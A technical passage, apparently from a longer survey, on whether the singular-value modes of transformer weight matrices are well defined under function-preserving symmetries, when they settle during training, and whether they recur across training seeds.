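In the toy model with four tokens, for example, "fire" is at (3, 1), so the direction (1, 0) gives it a score of 3. Rotating all the vectors by 90 degrees moves the direction to (0, 1) and "fire" to (−1, 3), and the score is still 3. But the old and new directions are perpendicular, so someone comparing their coordinates would conclude that the two networks had nothing in common, although they behave identically. Cosine similarities between directions from separately trained networks therefore mean little until the analyst has aligned the networks' streams.

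The theorem applies to networks with RMSNorm, which only divides the stream vector by its length before each layer. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that LayerNorm therefore does not allow every rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by building the removal into the matrices that write to the stream.

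Matrices with the same singular values can compute different functions. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses fine-tuning methods that multiply a weight matrix by an exact rotation without adjusting the rest of the network. The rotation preserves all the matrix's singular values but can change what the model does. Two networks with the same singular values might therefore read and write entirely different things.

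### Folding in the normalisation weights

SITH, the method for labelling CLIP's modes, merges the learned factors of each normalisation step into the matrix that follows:

W′ = W diag(a₁, a₂, …)

Folding the factors into W keeps the network's output the same but changes the SVD, because it stretches some axes more than others. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the factors are 3 and 1. Before folding, both singular values are 1, and any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid set of modes. After folding, the singular values are 3 and 1, and the modes lie along the axes.

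The folded matrix is better to decompose because it includes everything that happens between the normalised stream and the layer's output. Ashkboos and colleagues also have to fold in the scaling factors before rotating the stream, because scaling each coordinate separately ties the network to its original axes.

The final normalisation has its own factors a_i, which belong in the output matrix. Including them changes the score of token t for a direction d from e_t · d to the sum of a_i e_t(i) d(i) over all coordinates i. Two analysts could therefore get different token lists for the same direction if only one of them included these factors.

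### Rescaling a neuron in a gated MLP

In the gated MLPs of Llama and Gemma, a gate multiplies each output of W_up before W_down is applied. This allows a rescaling that is harder to remove.

Kim describes how multiplying one row of W_up by a constant and dividing the matching column of W_down by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. For example, if W_up has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the input (2, 1) gives outputs 2 and 3. Tripling the second row changes the outputs to 2 and 9. The gate still multiplies each output by the same number as before, so dividing the matching column of W_down by three cancels the change.

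The modes of W_up, however, are different.

| | Original rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Rescaled rows (1, 0) and (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1.62 and 0.62 | 4.30 and 0.70 |
| Gap | 1.00 | 3.61 |
| Angle of the top reading direction | 32° | 43° |
| Output of the MLP | Same | Same |

With other constants, the top reading direction could fall anywhere between the directions of the two rows, which are 0 and 45 degrees. The gap between the singular values also changes, so even a mode's stability under small perturbations depends on the constants as well as the function.

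The rescaling preserves the direction of each row and column, so single neurons are better defined than modes in this respect, even if their word lists are harder to interpret. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), ordinary MLPs allow the same kind of rescaling by a positive constant if their activation function is ReLU. GPT-2 uses a smoother activation function that doesn't allow this exactly, so the modes of its MLPs do not have this ambiguity.

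An analyst can remove the freedom by convention, for instance by rescaling each neuron until its row in W_up and its column in W_down have the same length. Kim recommends balancing paired weights this way before measuring them. Balancing eight public models required constants of only 0.837 to 1.077. In the small example, constants in that range would keep the top reading direction between 27 and 33 degrees, so the effect may be modest in practice. Compression can introduce larger differences, since Kim notes that some methods for storing models at lower precision rescale adjacent layers. A compressed copy could therefore have different modes from the original.

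### What two networks can be compared on

The table sets out how each change affects a transformer's modes.

| Change that preserves the function | Singular values | Directions in the stream | Token lists | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering MLP neurons | Same | Same | Same | Everything except the order of the neurons |
| New axes inside a head, separate matrices | May change | May change | May change | The subspace each matrix reads or writes in the stream |
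| New axes inside a head, OV and QK products | Same | Same | Same | The products |
| Rotating the stream | Same | Turn together | Same | Angles between directions in the same network |
| Folding in normalisation factors | May change | May change | May change | The product of the matrix and its factors |
| Rescaling neurons in a gated MLP | May change | May change | May change | The direction of each neuron's row and column |

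Token lists are convenient for comparing two language models that share a vocabulary, if the analyst treats normalisation and any gated MLPs the same way in both. But a list discards most of the information in a direction, so similar lists don't prove that two modes are the same. Another option is to run both models on the same text and compare how strongly each mode responds to each token. These responses don't depend on the residual stream's axes, though they vary with the text.

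Comparing the directions themselves requires aligning the two models first, for example with the rotation that best maps one model's token vectors onto the other's. The rotation should not be fitted to the modes, because some rotation can turn any set of perpendicular directions into any other set of the same size. Fitting it to the token vectors avoids this problem, since the modes play no part in the fit and more than 50,000 pairs of vectors constrain a rotation in 1,024 dimensions. When two singular values are close, the individual directions may have mixed differently in each model, so the comparison should use the principal angles between the subspaces that the modes span.

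Even after careful alignment, two networks' weights may still differ in ways that don't affect the function. Zhao and colleagues report that, for some networks with the tanh activation function, mathematicians have proved that the only weight changes that preserve the function are reordering neurons and flipping their signs. ReLU networks can allow other changes besides reordering and rescaling. For instance, a neuron that never activates can have many different input weights without affecting the output. Disagreement between two networks' modes is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the networks work differently.

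## When during training do the modes form and settle?

Two checkpoints, or saved copies, from one training run are easier to compare than two separately trained networks. Training changes the weights in small steps and never reorders the neurons or heads, so an analyst can compare a direction at step 10,000 with one at step 20,000 without aligning the networks first. An untrained matrix has a full set of random modes, which training must replace with modes that reflect the data. A label given to a mode during training describes the finished network only if that mode has stopped changing direction.

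### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out this process for a network simple enough to solve on paper. It has two weight matrices and no nonlinear function between them:

y = W₂W₁x

A single matrix could compute the same outputs. Training is still complicated, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other one.

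Suppose that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. Then all the information that training uses is in one matrix, Σ, the sum of yxᵀ over the training examples, which records how strongly each output goes with each input. Its SVD is

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a pattern in the data. Inputs along v go with outputs along u, and s is the strength of the connection. If training follows the gradient of the squared error in very small steps, the weights change according to

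τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where τ is one divided by the learning rate.

Saxe and colleagues solved these equations for a start that already lines up with the patterns. For each pattern, W₁ reads v and writes along some hidden direction r with strength p, and W₂ reads r and writes along u with strength q. The hidden directions of different patterns are perpendicular, so the patterns don't affect each other, and each one follows

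τ dp/dt = q(s − pq), τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The whole network turns v into au, where a = pq. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If both layers start equally strong, then p = q and p² + q² = 2a, so

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The strength a hardly grows while it is close to zero, rises fastest at s/2, and levels off at s. The time it takes to grow from a₀ to a is

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

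At half strength, a = s/2, this simplifies to (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). If one pattern has s = 4, another has s = 1, and both start at a₀ = 0.01, the strong pattern reaches half strength after (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ, and the weak one after (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.3τ.

| Time | Strong pattern (s = 4) | Weak pattern (s = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5τ | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
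| 0.75τ | 2.01 | 0.04 | 1.97 |
| 1.5τ | 3.99 | 0.17 | 3.82 |
| 2.3τ | 4.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.97 | 3.03 |

Decomposing the map W₂W₁ at 0.75τ would reveal the strong pattern and almost no trace of the weak one. The gap between their singular values is widest partway through training and narrows as the weak pattern catches up. Small changes to the weights shift a mode's direction less when the gap is wide, so they affect the strong mode's direction less at 1.5τ than at the end of training.

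If the hidden layer has only N neurons, the network can learn only N patterns. Saxe and colleagues showed that the only stable end point is for the network to learn the N strongest patterns, which together form the closest rank-N approximation to Σ.

In practice, the starting weights are random and don't line up with the patterns, so the patterns compete for hidden directions until those directions become perpendicular. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features drawn from a tree-like hierarchy. The formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well for both a linear network with small random starting weights and a nonlinear tanh network, although competition and the nonlinearity delayed learning. They caution that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task. *Neural networks* (2023), a review,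 notes that exact solutions also exist for linear networks with more layers, which also learn the patterns one by one.

### Outer directions come from the data, inner ones from the start

Let P and Q be diagonal matrices that hold the strengths p and q, and let the columns of U, V and R be the directions u, v and r. Then

W₁ = RPVᵀ, W₂ = UQRᵀ

W₂W₁ = UQRᵀRPVᵀ = UQPVᵀ

The hidden directions R cancel out of the product. The data determine the whole network's input and output directions, but R can be any set of perpendicular directions, and training never changes it in this solution. Two runs that start with different R end with the same map. Their first matrices have the same input directions and their second matrices have the same output directions, but the hidden directions between them differ.

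The initial weights also affect how the two layers share a pattern's strength, because p² − q² stays constant during training. A pattern with s = 4 ends with p = q = 2 if the layers start out balanced, and with p = 4 and q = 1 if p² − q² starts at 15. When the random initial weights are very small, p² − q² is close to zero, so the layers end up nearly balanced and their singular values are nearly the same in every run.

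Larger starting weights have more influence on the trained weights. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) analyses deep linear networks with wide layers and finds that gradient updates add only a few directions, which are statistically dependent on the random starting weights.

In a transformer, only the embedding and output matrices connect directly to the tokens. All the others lie between layers, where, according to the linear theory, the initialization would determine the modes' directions. If this also holds in transformers, a mode's word list should be more reproducible than its coordinates, because the list comes from comparing the mode with the vocabulary.

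### What survives in practical networks

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, followed the singular values and directions of four kinds of network through training: a VGG-16 that classified small photographs, a UNet that generated handwritten digits, an LSTM that recognised speech, and a transformer that modelled Wikipedia text. These experiments are also a chapter of Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026).

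As in the linear theory, the singular values grew unequally, with the largest growing fastest. Yunis summarises each spectrum by its effective rank, which is based on the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where pᵢ is now the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. Two equal singular values give 0.69, and values of 4 and 1 give 0.50. The effective rank of nearly all the matrices fell during training. Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, made it fall further. Yunis suggests that this happens because the penalty applies to every mode, whereas the loss depends mainly on the largest ones. In a test of that dependence, removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last left the loss close to that of the full model.

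The largest modes also settled first. For each of the top 100 modes of a matrix, Yunis compared the directions at step t with those at the final step T:

score = |u(t)·u(T)| × |v(t)·v(T)|

The score is 1 if both directions have reached their final orientation and 0.75 if both are still 30 degrees away from it. The top modes approached 1 well before training ended, and the lower modes did so later.

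A high score is good evidence that a mode has settled, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it is still changing. The score compares modes of the same rank, so if the fifth and sixth modes swap ranks, both score close to zero even though neither direction has changed. Two modes with nearly equal singular values can also mix while the plane they span stays the same. Some of the apparent movement among lower modes may therefore be reordering or mixing, and principal angles between groups of modes would help distinguish these from real changes in direction.

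Changes in the learning rate make it harder to tell when modes settle. In VGG-16, the scores changed sharply midway through training, which Yunis attributes to a tenfold cut in the learning rate. Smaller steps make any direction turn more slowly, whether or not it has settled. Continuing at the higher rate would show which modes had settled.

The linear theory assumes that each layer writes along the directions that the next layer reads, so that a pattern passes through without mixing. This assumption mostly failed when Yunis measured the overlap between one matrix's writing directions and the next one's reading directions. There was no alignment at the start, and the top modes showed only a weak sign of it soon after training began, which then faded. The transformer's query and key matrices, which have no nonlinear function between them, were one exception. Strong modes do outgrow weak ones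 in practical networks, but apparently through a different mechanism from the one in Saxe and colleagues' solution. An analyst also can't assume that the top mode of one layer feeds the top mode of the next.

Modes can also form late in training. In "grokking", a network fits its training examples quickly but performs badly on new ones until much later, when it suddenly improves. Yunis reproduced this in a small transformer that learned modular addition and in a 12-layer network that classified handwritten digits. In both, the effective rank of all the matrices fell as performance on new examples improved. In the addition model, neighbouring matrices first aligned at modes in the middle of the spectrum, and the alignment then moved towards the top. Someone who labelled only the largest modes before this change would have missed the ones that later carried the solution.

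### True labels and random labels

A network can also reach zero training error on labels that contain no pattern. In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues assigned random classes to images, and the networks memorised them. Yunis repeated this with a simple feedforward network, a VGG and an LSTM, and trained a second copy of each on the true labels. All the runs used a constant learning rate, so rate cuts could not complicate the results.

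The feedforward network reached zero error with both true and random labels, but its weights differed. With true labels, its middle matrices ended with a much lower effective rank. They also aligned with each other and stayed aligned, despite the nonlinear functions between them and the absence of weight decay. With random labels, the alignment appeared early and then disappeared. VGG and the LSTM showed a similar but weaker contrast, though the LSTM never fitted the random labels completely.

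Yunis suggests that the true classes share structure, which the weights can store in a few strong modes. Images with random labels have nothing in common except their pixels, so the network has to store almost a separate rule for each one. SVD would still produce a full, ordered set of modes for the memorising network, and the images that activate a mode most might even look alike. A low effective rank suggests that a matrix contains shared patterns worth labelling, but doesn't show which modes represent them. Language models probably need both kinds of storage, since they also have to memorise rare words and isolated facts.

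### The spectrum settles before the directions do

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two sizes of GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, which removes the spectrum's overall size but keeps its shape. They used cosine similarity to compare the weights and the spectrum at each step with their final state.

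The shape of the spectrum settled much earlier than the weights did in all four models. In GPT-2 Small, it changed by up to about 0.01 per step during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. After that it changed by only about 0.0001 per step, and the loss fell slowly. The same pattern appeared with different learning-rate schedules, with and without weight decay, and with either optimiser, AdamW (a common version of Adam) or Muon.

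The two cosines differ partly because singular values are never negative and always run from largest to smallest, which makes any two spectra look fairly similar by this measure. A flat spectrum and one that falls in a straight line to zero have a cosine of about 0.87, whereas two unrelated weight matrices would have a cosine near zero. The sharp drop in the change per step is better evidence that something happened around step 1,000, although small changes can add up over thousands of steps.

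The singular directions can change even when the spectrum stays the same. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) both have singular values 3 and 1, but the top mode lies along the first axis in one and the second axis in the other. The cosine between their spectra is 1, while the cosine between the matrices is 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues did not track the singular vectors, but their results imply that many were still turning. If the spectrum already has its final shape and the weights still differ from their final state by more than a constant factor, the difference must be in the singular vectors. The measurements don't show which ones, but together with Yunis's scores they suggest that a few leading modes settle early while a larger number of lower modes keep turning.

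For a simplified one-layer transformer, Zhang and colleagues proved that the spectrum's change per step eventually falls below a bound proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. The proof assumes that the weights keep growing, so each update becomes smaller relative to them. The experiments fit this. When the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold at steps 10,200 and 15,300 of one run, the spectrum immediately became steadier and the loss began to fall again. The spectrum can therefore be steady while the network is still learning, and the steadiness may come more from small steps than from any structure the network has reached. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made the spectrum less steady but led to a lower final loss.

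Random noise in training affects the gaps too. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, modelled the weights under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. In their equation, every other singular value σⱼ pushes σₖ by an amount proportional to

σₖ / (σₖ² − σⱼ²)

For values of 2 and 1, the upward push on the larger is 0.67. For 1.01 and 1, it is about 50, and the downward push on the smaller is similar in size. Nearly equal values therefore tend to move apart.

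The effect is strong only when two values are very close, so it doesn't produce wide gaps. While they are close, the same noise also keeps mixing their directions. Olsen and colleagues assume noise of equal strength in every direction, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. They used the equation to predict the top eight singular values of a layer in a small image classifier. It reproduced the faster rise of the leading values, but its predictions began to drift from the actual values after about 300 of 800 batches.

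### Muon and Adam

Adam, long the standard optimiser for language models, scales the update for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have used for models with up to a trillion parameters, instead acts on the modes of the update. It takes a running sum of recent gradients and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, at least approximately:

s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … becomes u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

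The difference appears in a linear network with one matrix that starts at zero and has to learn two patterns, of strength 4 and 1. Under plain gradient descent, the two modes grow in a ratio of 4 to 1 throughout. Under an idealised Muon with very small steps and no running sum, they grow at the same speed until the weak pattern is complete. Until then the modes are equal in strength, so the matrix doesn't single out either direction. The strong mode then grows on to 4, and both optimisers end with the same matrix. A large network has many possible end points and rarely reaches one exactly, so the difference can persist.

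Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared the two optimisers on a language model with 160 million parameters, using ten seeds. Muon produced flatter spectra from the start of training, and they hardly varied between seeds. Adam's spectra fluctuated during training and depended strongly on the seed. In a separate test on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, models trained with Muon learned facts about rarely mentioned people better than those trained with Adam. If rare facts occupy the lower modes, labelling only the top modes of a matrix would leave out more of what the network learned when it was trained with Muon.

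Muon also reached a lower loss, so some of the difference in the spectra might come from comparing a better-trained model with a worse one. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) largely avoid this problem in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* They trained two models with 561 million parameters, one with each optimiser, and tuned them to similar benchmark scores. They measured stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It is 2 for two equal singular values and 1.06 for values of 4 and 1. The query, key and value matrices of the Muon model kept a notably higher stable rank. Qu and colleagues cite similar observations in larger models.

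*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reports flatter spectra under Muon than under AdamW in a language model with 124 million parameters. One attention matrix had an effective rank, by the paper's definition, of 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. The result is less uniform for images. In a small vision transformer, Muon again preserved the rank, but AdamW's rank did not collapse as it had on text. AdamW also performed better than Muon there, whereas Muon had performed better in the language experiments. These results need some caution because the language model's spectra come from a single seed and an AI system wrote all but one section of the paper. The paper also still contains a placeholder where one of its figures should be.

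Flatter spectra should make individual directions less stable, because singular values in a narrower range have smaller gaps between them. In Millidge and Black's attention head, the gap below the top mode was roughly 0.44, so a change of size 0.03 could turn that mode by at most about 4 degrees. If the head's 64 singular values fell evenly from 5.4 to 3, the sum of their squares would be about the same, but every gap would be about 0.04, and the same change could turn the top mode by a large angle. The smallest modes would be about as poorly separated as before, so the leading modes, which researchers usually label, would lose the most stability.

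This is an inference from the perturbation bounds, and none of these studies measured how far the directions turn under each optimiser. The effect also depends on the size and direction of the updates, which differ between Muon and Adam. Zhang and colleagues found that the shape of the spectrum changed about ten times less per step with Muon than with Adam. If the inference is right, a network trained with Muon could have a steadier spectrum but less steady modes than one trained with Adam.

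### From one checkpoint to a later one

Suppose that an analyst labels the top mode of a matrix at one checkpoint and wants to know whether the label will still hold at a later one. If the top two singular values are 10 and 9.5 and the weights have since changed by a matrix of size 0.1, Wedin's bound gives

sin θ ≤ 0.1 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25

so neither of the mode's directions has turned by more than about 14 degrees. The later score on Yunis's measure would be at least 0.94. Over a long stretch of training, the change in the weights usually exceeds the gap, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The analyst then has to decompose the later checkpoint and compare the directions themselves. It is safer to match modes by similarity than by rank.

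A mode's word list may change even if its direction is stable, because the output matrix is also still training. Projecting the old direction through both the old and the new output matrix would show whether the vocabulary's vectors changed or the mode did. The mode's role can also change if later layers start to use its output differently, which only a new ablation would reveal.

There is a reasonable case for carrying a label forward to the end of the same run if it describes a leading mode with a wide gap, late in training and after the learning rate has fallen. The case is much weaker for lower modes, or before a planned change in the learning rate. An early set of labels is also likely to be incomplete. In the linear network at 0.75τ, a label for the strong pattern would stay correct for the rest of training, but the weak pattern had reached only 4 per cent of its final strength.

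## Do separately trained networks have the same modes?

Two training runs that differ only in their seed start from unrelated random weights, so an analyst has to align the networks before comparing their directions. How closely the runs agree also depends on the measure. Two networks can have nearly identical singular values but unrelated directions, and directions that look unrelated can carry the same information.

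### Measures of agreement

| Measure | What it can miss | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Spectra | Which directions the singular values belong to | Almost complete for untrained matrices of the same shape |
| Closest single directions | Modes that have mixed within a shared subspace | Best cosine of about 0.11 among 1,024 candidates in 1,024 dimensions |
| Principal angles | Differences between directions inside the subspace | Average squared cosine of k/n for k-dimensional subspaces of n dimensions |
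| Token labels | Everything in a direction beyond its top tokens | Depends on how many tokens unrelated modes share |

Spectra are easiest to compare because they need no alignment. But the Marchenko-Pastur law implies that two large random matrices of the same shape and scale have almost the same spectrum, so the spectra of two networks would nearly match even before training. Agreement is informative only where training has moved the singular values away from their starting distribution.

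Comparing single directions between networks requires a common set of axes, for example from a rotation fitted to the token vectors. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, ignoring the sign. But a search for the closest match picks the largest cosine, which for random directions would be about 0.08 with 64 candidates and 0.11 with 1,024. Matching can also fail when two modes have similar singular values. If the second network's two modes lie in the same plane as the first's but are rotated 45 degrees within it, no cosine exceeds 0.71.

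The principal angles between the two planes would be zero in that case. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. The squared cosines of the angles average 1/16 for two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional stream, and 1/2 for two random 512-dimensional ones.

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) compared the overlap between seeds with a random baseline. They applied singular value decomposition to a matrix that records how each of a small network's 4,810 trained weights would respond to a small change in each initial weight. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1, so training left changes along those directions almost unaltered. Any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space share at least 1,190 dimensions, so the subspaces from two seeds had to overlap substantially. They were still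 much closer to each other than random subspaces of the same size. This result concerns the directions that training leaves almost unaltered, not the modes of a weight matrix.

Token labels can be compared even when two networks use different axes, but it is hard to calculate how many would match by chance. Two lists of 50 tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would rarely share a token, but the first modes of two unrelated heads may share many because both sort tokens by frequency. The baseline should therefore use token lists from real modes that have not been matched to each other.

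*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders with three seeds on the output matrix of one language model, Qwen3.5-2B, and collects groups of related tokens from each. A new run recovered 72 to 75 per cent of the tokens on which two earlier runs had agreed. A baseline that simply looked up nearest neighbours in the output matrix recovered 43 to 49 per cent, so the geometry of the vocabulary could account for more than half of the apparent agreement. The higher figures also overstate the agreement between runs, because the reference lists left out every token on which the first two runs disagreed.

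The decoding itself can also change between runs. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) scored each patch of an image by how strongly its vector pointed to the correct class. The object scored highest in some vision transformers, and the background scored highest in others. In controlled experiments, the task and the data changed the probability of each outcome but did not determine which one a run produced. Decoding two equally accurate image models could therefore give opposite labels. Language models are probably less prone to this, because training applies their output matrix at every token position rather than to one special token.

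### Ten runs of an image classifier

Ito and colleagues trained several image classifiers ten times each, using different random seeds. Two were MLPs with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothing. The others were wide versions of the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet20, for small photographs. In the hidden layers, the singular values were almost the same across the ten copies of each network. In the output layer, they differed by roughly a constant factor, which affects how confident a network is but not which class it picks.

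This may not hold for all networks. In the experiments comparing Muon with Adam on a language model, the spectra of networks trained with Adam depended strongly on the seed. Ito and colleagues also used Adam, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

To compare directions, they reordered the hidden units of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. For two matrices A and B, with modes (σᵢ, uᵢ, vᵢ) and (σ′ⱼ, u′ⱼ, v′ⱼ), the squared distance is

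‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢσ′ⱼ(uᵢ·u′ⱼ)(vᵢ·v′ⱼ)

Reordering changes only the double sum, in which pairs of large singular values count most. The search therefore tries hardest to line up the leading modes. The researchers measured its success with the same sum without the singular values, divided by the number of modes n:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)(vᵢ·v′ⱼ)

They added up the sums and mode counts over all layers. R is 1 if every mode has an exact counterpart. R was almost zero before reordering. Afterwards it was clearly positive, and larger when they counted only modes with a singular value above 30 per cent of the largest, but it still reached only about 0.2 in VGG11 and ResNet20.

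The distance between the weights fell by only 7 to 20 per cent. If the two networks' weights were initially perpendicular and equally large, reducing the distance by a fraction r gives them a cosine of 1 − (1 − r)². The table gives this implied cosine and the accuracy of a merged network made by averaging the two networks' weights.

| Network | Distance cut (%) | Implied cosine | Accuracy after merging (%) | R with another reordering |
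|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 20.3 | 0.36 | 98.4 | 0.21 |
| MLP, clothing | 17.9 | 0.33 | 88.3 | 0.08 |
| ResNet20, photographs | 7.0 | 0.13 | 88.8 | 0.01 |
| VGG11, photographs | 6.6 | 0.13 | 85.5 | 0.04 |

Some of the cosine could come from the search, because the best of so many possible orders will make even unrelated weights look somewhat alike. The digit MLP has about 930,000 weights and (512!)³ possible orders of its hidden units. If its weights were independent random numbers of equal size, the best order could give a cosine of at most about 0.13, so 0.36 is well above chance. The chance level is even lower for the wider convolutional networks.

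Merging works despite the small cosine because the inputs to the hidden layers lie mostly along the leading reading directions. Two matrices that agree on those directions produce similar outputs, however much their other modes differ. But successful merging doesn't prove that the modes agree. The last column of the table comes from a different search, which used data to minimise the merged network's error directly. That search also produced mergeable networks, but with hardly any alignment in three of the four cases.

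A test with three networks gives better evidence. The researchers matched networks b and c to network a separately, then merged b with c. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points for VGG11 and 7.2 for ResNet20 when they used the order that minimised weight distance, and by 32.0 and 34.5 points when they used the order that minimised error. Matching the weights apparently finds something all three networks have in common, whereas the error-based search finds an arrangement that suits one pair.

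R is less suited to showing that individual modes recur, because it can be high when a group of modes maps the same inputs to the same outputs only as a whole. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has its modes along the diagonals, and the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has its modes along the axes. Every mode of one matrix is 45 degrees from every mode of the other, so each of the four products in the sum is 1/2. They add up to 2, which makes R equal to 1 even though no modes match. A low R is more conclusive, since R would be 1 if all the modes matched. The convolutional networks' R of 0.2 rules out a general one-to-one match, even among the leading modes.

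### Different subspaces, the same information

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for agreement in what networks compute rather than in their weights. The method also uses SVD, but on a different matrix. H holds a layer's activations, with one row per input and the average subtracted. J holds the sensitivities, which record how much each relevant output would change with each activation. The SVD of

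HJᵀ

finds directions that are both active and relevant to the task. The leading directions span what Schiffman calls the core. These are not modes of a weight matrix, and finding them requires data and a chosen task.

In the first experiment, three one-layer transformers with different seeds learned to predict random sequences made up of four symbols, in which each symbol's probabilities depended only on the previous symbol. All three predicted almost as well as possible, but the cosine similarity between their weights was near zero. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional stream. Removing the core reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only the core preserved accuracy.

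The angles between the cores were 75 to 90 degrees, about the same as between random subspaces. Random subspaces would have an average squared cosine of 3/64, or about 0.05, and angles in this range give at most 0.07. Schiffman did not rotate the streams into common axes before measuring the angles. Two rotated copies of a single network could have given the same result, so the angles don't show that the networks work differently.

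Schiffman then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a direction in each core so that activity along the two correlates as strongly as possible over the same inputs, then finds further pairs the same way. The correlations averaged about 0.99, so the cores contain the same information up to a linear change of coordinates.

This agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because an ideal predictor needs to know only which of the four symbols came last. If a core records only this, its activity falls at four points in three dimensions. A linear change of coordinates plus a shift can turn any four such points into any other four, as long as neither set lies in a plane. The correlation would then be perfect however the networks worked internally. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how each core's state changes from one symbol to the next, and the rule's eigenvalues closely matched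 those of the process that generated the data. This match would also follow from the same arrangement of points.

### Different rotations for the same sum

Modular addition leaves networks more choice. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Earlier research had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add by rotating. In one version, the number a sits at the angle

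2πka / 53

and adding b turns the circle by 2πkb/53. Any whole number k from 1 to 26 works. When the networks began to answer new sums correctly, the rule for adding 1 became a set of rotations in all three. But the runs used different values of k, and each used more than the one it needed.

Unlike the angles between the cores, this difference would remain after any rotation of the stream, and it would change the labels. For a direction pointing from the centre of the circle to the number 0, the top tokens would be 0, 1, 52, 2 and 51 with k = 1, but 0, 21, 32, 11 and 42 with k = 5. An analyst would label the first direction "numbers near zero" and might find no theme in the second, although both networks solve the same task by the same method. *Context Staircase* (2026) found that the main frequency in the token vectors varied across ten seeds, in both ordinary and modular addition, even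 with the same data, architecture and training settings.

Training length may matter too. When Schiffman continued training with weight decay for ten times as long, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Switching off weight decay after the networks had learned the task kept the number of rotations small. If every run eventually used all 26 rotations, the choice of k would no longer distinguish them, so two networks could disagree more early in training than later.

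The analogy with language is limited because the symmetry of the task makes the 26 rotations interchangeable, and no such symmetry exists between "rain" and "dogs". However, a language model may have several equally good ways to divide a subject among the modes of a head.

### What sparse autoencoders suggest

Researchers have studied seed dependence in far more detail for sparse autoencoders than for weight modes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on activations from one layer of GPT-2. All received the same activations in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in that run.

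About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and automatic descriptions linked them more often to fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

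Individual unstable features rarely recurred across runs, but together they spanned similar subspaces in every run. The leading singular directions of one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features almost as well as its own. These subspaces are large, with an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of arbitrary vectors, so only overlap above that level is evidence that the runs share a subspace.

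The researchers also tested the idea on artificial data with known features. They placed 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and 20 more in a single plane. The first 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. An autoencoder can find such a plane reliably and still split it into different directions each time. Modes with nearly equal singular values have a similar ambiguity.

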